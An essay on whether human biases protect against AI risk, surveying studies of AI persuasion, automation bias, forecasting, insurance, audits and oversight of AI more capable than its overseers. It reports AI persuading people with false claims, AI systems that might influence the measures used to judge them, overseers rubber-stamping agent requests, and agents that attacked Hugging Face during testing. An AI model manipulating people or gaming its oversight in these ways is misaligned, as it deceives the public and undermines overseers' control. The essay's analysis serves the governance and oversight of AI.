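*Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, defends people who look irrational because they reject a sound argument merely for its strange conclusion. Its author, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who had rewritten ancient history around collisions between planets. The book convinced him, then the rebuttals did, and then the replies to the rebuttals. Other eccentric historians were nearly as persuasive, but their theories contradicted each other, so at least some of them had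 to be wrong. Alexander concluded that he could not judge arguments in this field and should believe the professors.

Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to revise a probability in the light of evidence, supports him. Suppose someone thinks a strange claim has a 5% chance of being true, and then hears a convincing argument for it. If they would find such an argument for 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, they should raise their estimate to:

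(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = about 14%

But if skilled advocates can make an equally convincing case for 90% of false claims, the estimate should stay at 5%, because being convinced isn't evidence for someone who can't tell good arguments from bad ones.

The habit of distrusting arguments one can't refute could stop a brilliant engineer from talking a board or a minister into an experiment that ordinary caution would rule out. Alexander suggests, though he offers no test of the idea, that some well-educated people become terrorists because they never learned this habit.

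But the case for worrying about powerful AI is also a long argument with a strange conclusion and no past catastrophes to support it. Someone who distrusts all such arguments will dismiss the warning as readily as the sales pitch and carry on as before, which means letting companies continue to build more capable systems every few months. Alexander accepts that this distrust has a drawback. He thinks people who take strange ideas seriously are more likely to go badly wrong, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody believes is false.

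The people who have this defence may also not be the ones who make the decisions. According to Alexander, those who take ideas most seriously tend to be very intelligent, and AI laboratories presumably employ many such people.

### When the clever argument comes from an AI

Distrust of arguments is useful only if it holds up against a skilled persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) compared AI systems with very skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

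In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages, usually for about 14 minutes, with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The human persuaders included ordinary people recruited online, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, and professional canvassers. There were also 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters voted on which proposals to use, spent about eight hours researching them for pay and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI still changed opinions more than any of these groups:

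| Human persuaders | Their effect compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Coaching the humans did not help much. Forty-three of the debaters spent another eight hours with a tool that showed them how much each conversation had changed the other person's view and what the AI would have written instead. They became about one point more persuasive, a difference that could be due to chance, and remained 4.1 points behind the AI.

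The AI seems to have won by writing more. It wrote about 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg's team made the AI write at roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. With these limits, the AI also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

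False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up. Of the participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human. These people did not behave as Alexander recommends. Knowing more about the issue gave some protection, but the AI still had a lead of 5.4 points among people who knew more, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

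The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving each participant a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is not distinguishable from zero. By then, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. But a temporary change of mind can have permanent results if it happens just before an election or just before an official approves the release of a model.

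The participants were also paid to have a long text conversation with a stranger, with little at stake. People may be harder to persuade face to face, or when a friend has advised them otherwise. An official who knows that an AI company wants a certain answer has more reason to be on guard than someone taking an online survey. However, Hackenburg and colleagues note that earlier research did not find messages less persuasive when they were labeled as AI-written.

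These experiments suggest that public attitudes to AI, including the biases that might protect people, could come to depend on who controls the most persuasive systems. They do not show that AI will make people reckless, because an AI could use its persuasive skill to argue for or against caution.

### Fear as a guide

Frightened people demand restraint, but they may restrain the wrong thing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, although driving is more dangerous. Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths in the following year. Germany's nuclear phase-out is a similar case. People who picture dangerous AI as an armed robot might demand a ban on such robots and pay little attention to software agents that can break into computer networks.

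Fear does not reliably lead to restraint. It helped start the atomic bomb project, and people now often cite fear of China as a reason not to slow AI down.

Fear also fades faster than many dangers do, as flood insurance sales show. Suppose a technology has a 1% risk of causing a disaster each year, and a frightening incident leads a country to suspend it for three years. Over the next 30 years, the chance of at least one disaster falls only from 26% to 24%, unless someone uses the pause to make the technology safer.

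A government that expects public fear to fade has a reason to legislate quickly, and may do it badly. In May 1991 a pit bull terrier severely injured a six-year-old girl in the English city of Bradford. By the end of July, Parliament had passed the Dangerous Dogs Act, which banned people from breeding or selling pit bulls and a few other types. Critics have complained ever since that the law defines dangerous dogs by their appearance, when a dog of any breed can be dangerous if its owner trains it badly.

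Other people can profit from fear. The American economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both gain when a town bans Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban on moral grounds, and bootleggers face no legal competition that day. Similarly, a large AI company might support an expensive licensing system partly because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply. The licences might still be a good idea, but nobody could tell from the public's fear whether the rules fit the danger.

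Finally, the people who are afraid often can't block the decision. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but none of them can halt a training run by refusing to use a chatbot, and the most optimistic developer can go ahead even if everyone else is afraid.

### Would more rational people be more dangerous?

Irrationality offers uneven protection, but one objection to trying to become more rational is that rationality in the classical sense only makes people better at getting what they want. If they want something selfish, a clearer view of the odds could make them more dangerous.

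Suppose an executive must decide whether to release a system that has a 5% chance of causing a disaster. If the system is safe, he will collect the full benefit of 2. A disaster would cause society a loss of 100, of which he would bear only 10. If he judges the odds correctly, he compares an expected loss of 0.5 with an expected gain of 1.9 and releases the system, although society can expect to lose 5. If an irrational dread of AI made him treat the risk as 20%, he would compare a loss of 2 with a gain of 1.6 and hold the system back, so correcting his estimate would put everyone else in danger.

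A more rational executive might also be better at concealing faults, winning over officials and finding gaps in the rules. The objection is therefore valid, though limited.

But people who choose to build AI probably underestimate its danger more often than they exaggerate it. The biases that Critch thought most likely to affect developers, such as optimism and the illusion of control, would have this effect. Suppose the executive would bear 50 of the 100 himself. At the true odds, his expected loss is 2.5 and he holds the system back. If optimism makes him think the risk is only 1%, he calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and releases it. In this case, correcting his error protects everyone, even though he is still selfish.

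The effect on safety therefore depends on whose errors are corrected. If better information reassured a nervous public but had no effect on overconfident developers, people would be more rational on average but less safe. If it reached the developers first, it could make people safer. But even perfectly accurate beliefs would not be enough to make an executive hold the system back if he would bear only a tenth of the harm. Someone would have to make him bear more of the loss or take the decision away from him.

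## Can institutions make up for the limits of individual judgement?

Better information could stop an overconfident executive from taking a reckless risk, but not a selfish executive who would suffer only a tenth of the harm. The selfish executive needs different incentives or a rule he can't break. Institutions can provide information, incentives and rules. Some of these measures have worked well in other fields, but few have been in place long enough in AI to show results.

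### Training people to avoid biases

The most direct remedy is to teach people about their errors. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), the psychologist Carey Morewedge and colleagues tested computer games and instructional videos about six biases, including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced biases by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced them by at least 19% both times.

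Better scores on a test of bias are useful only if people also make better decisions outside the test. Morewedge and two colleagues therefore gave one of the games to 316 business students. Either before or after playing, the students decided in class whether a racing team should enter a car whose engine might fail, a disguised version of the decision to launch *Challenger*. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Debiasing Your Decisions*, students who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose to race, and the difference was as large after six weeks as after 11 days.

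*Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, the researchers' own account, mentions a concern that such training could interfere with heuristics that usually work. The racing case can't settle this because the right answer was not to race, so students who had only become more timid would have done just as well. A fairer test would add a second case in which racing was safe.

*Debiasing Through Observational Learning* reports that training also reduced overconfidence and the habit of persisting with failing projects, with effects lasting up to three months. Both errors are common among software developers, but reducing them would not change the developers' deadlines, rivals or share options.

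### Keeping score of forecasts

Forecasting tournaments correct overconfidence in another way, by showing people how often they are wrong. Organisers usually grade each forecast with a Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

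From 2011 to 2015 an American intelligence research agency ran a forecasting tournament on world events, such as elections and wars. Welton Chang and colleagues, including Philip Tetlock, reported in 2016 that less than an hour of training made forecasters 6–11% more accurate than untrained ones. The organisers improved accuracy further by identifying the best forecasters and putting them in teams.

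Scores are much less useful for forecasts of rare catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster puts the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another puts it at 0.01%. The second will score slightly better in every year without a catastrophe, even if the first is right. A catastrophe would reverse their ranking, but too late for the first forecaster's estimate to help prevent it.

Tournament organisers can instead ask about smaller events that might come before a catastrophe, such as whether an AI agent will break out of a test this year. Forecasts of these events would help people plan, but accuracy on short-term questions has so far been of little use in working out who is right about long-term risk.

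### Estimating disasters that have never happened

Forecasters can answer only the questions that somebody thinks to ask. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to find questions nobody has asked. One group writes detailed stories about possible AI disasters. A separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for a living, then estimates how often each disaster would happen and how much damage it would do. The process then repeats with a new story.

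The United States already does part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta. It specified the street corner, the size of the bomb and the wind direction. It did not ask them to estimate how likely the attack was, which is harder.

The method adds up the losses from disasters that have happened and those that people have only imagined:

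expected yearly loss = Σ yearly frequency × average damage

Suppose past incidents suggest a loss of $1 billion a year. The writers imagine an AI system disabling a power grid, and the underwriters estimate that this would happen once in 200 years and cost $400 billion. That adds $2 billion a year, for a total of $3 billion. An analyst who had a one in four chance of thinking of the grid failure unaided would underestimate the total by $1.5 billion on average.

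Carpenter and colleagues prove a general version of this result, but it follows almost directly from their assumptions. They measure the other analyst's error against the speculators' estimate, so the proof shows that leaving out a risk lowers the total, not that $3 billion is correct. They haven't tested the method, and they acknowledge that nobody can check an estimate against a disaster that hasn't happened.

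Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart is meant to stop a frightening story from seeming more probable than it is. It could therefore calm exaggerated fears as well as reveal neglected dangers. But underwriters may still find a detailed story more convincing, even though each added detail makes it less likely. If a disaster needs five steps, each with an even chance of following the last, its probability is only about 3%. One safeguard would be to show some underwriters a brief version of a scenario and others the full version. If those who saw the full version gave it a higher probability, the details would be misleading them.

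The stories could be useful even if the numbers are poor. Carpenter's team want each story to include a point at which somebody could have prevented the disaster, so that governments can prepare. They also warn that criminals could learn from the stories, and that a hostile AI system might choose an attack nobody had written about.

### Liability and compulsory insurance

Better estimates won't restrain a developer who expects other people to suffer most of the harm. Liability law is meant to change this by making those who cause damage pay for it. But a company can't pay more than it owns. If a company worth $500 billion causes $5 trillion of damage, it can pay at most a tenth, so other people still bear most of the harm, as they do with the selfish executive. Lawsuits also take years, so a present-biased manager may give them little thought.

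Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that compulsory insurance could bring those future costs into the present. He works for a company that specialises in AI insurance, though he says it did not fund the research.

Suppose a developer faces a 5% chance each year of having to pay $2 billion in damages. Safeguards costing $40 million a year would reduce the chance to 2%, which lowers the expected loss from $100 million to $40 million, so they are worth buying. But an optimistic developer that thinks the risk is only 1%, and that safeguards would reduce it to 0.4%, expects to save $12 million and doesn't buy them. An insurer that knew the true odds could offer to reduce the premium by $60 million if the developer bought the safeguards. The developer would then buy them without changing its mind about the danger.

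Insurance can also make people careless because somebody else will pay, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts to prevent it outweigh this effect. American Nuclear Insurers, for example, employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants and charges each plant according to its findings. Trout cites studies of pollution insurance in which cover for frequent, small spills sometimes made companies less careful, while cover for catastrophic spills seemed to make them more careful.

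He therefore recommends requiring only a few leading developers to buy insurance, and only against catastrophes, with cover of about $2 billion or more. The developers could not exclude the worst risks from the policy or insure themselves through a subsidiary. If many companies had to buy $100 million of cover for all kinds of harm, he expects insurers would exclude catastrophes where they could, compete on price and wait until claims came in to learn about the risk.

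Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell the larger policies. Trout suggests that developers form a mutual, an insurer they own together. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so it would have a reason to monitor the other members and share safety research. If developers could not agree to form a mutual, the government could require insurers to provide the cover jointly.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against hacking, doubt that insurers could tell a careful AI developer from a careless one. If they can't, both developers in the example pay the same premium, whatever their safeguards. Trout accepts that this is a serious problem, but replies that even a crude premium based on company size would discourage companies from deploying AI too widely, and that insurers could refuse to cover companies without certain safeguards.

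Insurers have also overlooked major risks, including the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the long closures of businesses during Covid-19. A $2 billion policy would cover only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster, and no policy could compensate anyone for human extinction. Trout thinks that, beyond a certain point, higher coverage limits would not lead to much more caution. That is plausible if the same precautions prevent small and large disasters, but less so if the largest have different causes.

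### Deciding in advance

Another way to restrain a developer is to have it choose its safeguards before it has a product to sell. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has proposed doing this with "if-then" commitments. For example, if a model can advise on biological weapons as well as a human expert, then its developer must not release it until certain protections are in place. The dangerous ability is called a capability threshold.

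Agreeing to a penalty in advance can help with present bias. The present-biased developer described earlier put off safety work costing 10 because the loss it would prevent felt like only 8.4. If the developer had already agreed to pay an immediate penalty of 2 for skipping the work, doing it would save 8.4 + 2 = 10.4, which is more than it costs, so the developer would do it. A small penalty is enough here because the felt benefit of the work was only 1.6 less than its cost.

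Competition is harder to overcome. If skipping the work also gave the developer a lead worth 50 over a rival, the penalty would have to exceed 50. A company can also rewrite a promise it made only to itself, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

Somebody must also decide whether a model has reached the threshold, and a developer that tests its own model has a reason to find that it hasn't. An outside auditor may have the same reason if the developer chooses and pays it. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and these auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment there in which some factories were randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other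 inspectors repeated some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely than those chosen by the factories to report falsely that a factory had met the standard, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

Auditing AI is harder than auditing pollution because there is no agreed unit for measuring a dangerous ability. But the experiment shows that an auditor's independence depends on who hires and pays them, and on whether anyone checks their work.

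### Voluntary and binding rules

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Employees, journalists and investors can still press a company to keep its public promise. How useful the audits are will depend on the same details that mattered in Gujarat.

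The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models sold in Europe to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, have independent experts evaluate a model, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

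A company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined at most €1.5 billion. If it thought it had a 1 in 5 chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €300 million, and it would still break the rules for a gain of €1 billion. An order to withdraw the model is harder to treat as a business expense. But the Act mainly applies to models that companies put on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

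New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines won't deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so the law's main effect will probably come from the information it makes public.

### Why human overseers miss errors

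Many laws rely on a person to catch an AI system's mistakes, but people tend to trust a machine's advice over other evidence, a tendency called automation bias. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, students monitored gauges in a simulated cockpit. Those without a computer aid missed 3% of the events they were meant to notice. Those with one missed 41% of the events that it failed to point out. When the aid gave wrong advice, they followed it 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

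Experts make the same mistake. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
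| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Trusting a reliable machine can be a sensible use of limited time. If an AI agent asks for approval 1,000 times and makes one dangerous request, a supervisor who spends a minute on each will need almost 17 hours to check them all, and most people would start approving them without checking long before then.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them. He also argued that human oversight makes faulty systems seem acceptable and lets the agencies that bought them blame the overseers. Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that its staff can oversee it, and then get approval through a public, democratic process.

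Later research mostly supports his doubts. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. The combination did better when people alone were more accurate than the AI, and worse when the AI was more accurate. Human oversight may therefore become less useful as AI improves, at least for catching ordinary errors.

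The European AI Act requires companies to make the people overseeing high-risk systems aware of automation bias, although the EU has postponed those duties until at least December 2027. Awareness may not be enough, because a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey found that neither training nor instructions could prevent the bias.

### Can AI help people judge AI?

AI systems might help people overcome some of these limits. In a 2024 study by Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, 991 people made forecasts with the help of a chatbot. Access to either of two more advanced assistants made people 24–28% more accurate than a control group whose weaker chatbot offered no forecasts. The researchers had told one assistant to follow the methods of superforecasters and the other to be overconfident and ignore base rates, so better forecasts do not prove that the adviser reasons well.

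AI may also help groups deliberate. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system that uses the opinions of people in a group to draft a statement they might all accept. In experiments with more than 5,000 people in Britain, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants' views also moved closer together. However, a group can still agree on a mistaken view.

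People will most want AI's help with questions they can't answer themselves, but they also can't check its advice on those questions. Experiments by Hackenburg's team suggest that an AI system could sound convincing even if it was wrong or favoured its developer.

One proposed solution is to have two AI systems argue for opposite answers, so that each has a reason to expose the other's errors. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the human judges could not read. The judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. But a tool showed the judges which of the debaters' quotations really came from the story, giving them some facts to rely on. Debaters arguing about what a future AI system will do would have no such text to quote.

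### Governing something more capable than its governors

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that theories of government have always assumed that governors and the governed have roughly similar minds. Central banks show why this matters. Most legislators could not set interest rates, but they can read the bank's minutes and question and eventually replace its governor. They can also see whether prices are rising. These other checks still work if the minutes are vague.

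Suppose there are three such checks and each misses 10% of serious errors. If they fail independently, all three will miss only one serious error in 1,000 (0.1³). But if each depends on the overseers understanding what the institution is doing, they may all miss the same errors, up to one in ten. Rost expects this to happen when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers. He mainly considers AI systems that people have given authority to govern, but thinks the problem also applies to systems that people are trying to regulate.

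More transparency would solve only part of the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a program used in criminal sentencing whose maker kept its workings secret. The program was fairly simple, so experts could have understood it if the company had disclosed them. Rost distinguishes this kind of secrecy from reasoning that people could not follow even with full access.

People often trust experts whose reasoning they don't understand because the experts' past advice turned out well. Rost thinks this is the most promising basis for accepting an AI system's authority, but sees two difficulties. The system's actions may have such large effects that nobody can tell what would have happened without it, and it may learn to influence the measures people use to judge it. A good record on small decisions is also weak evidence of how well the system will make its first irreversible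 one.

Part of Rost's conclusion follows from his definition of a "radical" difference in ability, which is one where overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work. How far AI must surpass people before that happens is an open question. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Someone who could not find the two primes that multiply to give 8,633 can easily confirm that 89 × 97 does. Rost suggests limiting AI's authority to areas where people can judge the results, and having several systems check each other. Using several systems would help less if similar training had given them the same faults.

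### Do institutions inherit their members' faults?

Sceptics point out that regulators, insurers and auditors are also people with limited judgement. The sociologist John Downer, whom Trout quotes, notes that managers hold their posts for only a few years and must satisfy investors every quarter, so it is hard to make them prioritise very rare accidents. Insurance has a similar weakness, because an underwriter may earn a bonus for selling a policy and leave the losses to a successor.

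Groups can make individual errors worse. If nine people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly and judge independently, the majority will be right about 73% of the time. If a shared bias lowers each person's chance to 40%, the majority will be right only about 27% of the time, and adding more members with the same bias would lower that further.

Civil aviation, in which ordinary people operate dangerous machines very safely, is the best evidence that institutions can make up for the limits of individual judgement. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated in 2024 that airline passengers worldwide had a 1 in 350,000 chance of being killed each time they boarded a flight in 1968–1977, and a 1 in 13.7 million chance in 2018–2022, about 39 times lower. Pilots' rationality did not improve nearly that much over the period, but aircraft improved, and airlines adopted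 checklists and trained junior crew to challenge their captains.

The industry also changed how it learns from near misses. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate airlines, and receive some protection from penalties. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway therefore has a reason to report it. When an aircraft crashes, investigators from a separate agency look for the causes and publish what they find for every airline to read.

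But the incentives of those involved still affect aviation safety. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after faulty sensor readings caused an automatic system to push their noses down. Boeing was competing with Airbus and wanted to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. The American regulator had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing employees.

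Downer argues that airliners became so safe because their designs change slowly and engineers have learned from decades of flights and crashes. AI developers release new models every few months, and they might not get to learn from a catastrophe. They can study smaller failures, and METR's report on the attack on Hugging Face resembled an air-accident investigation. But METR can't legally compel a company to hand over evidence, as official crash investigators can.
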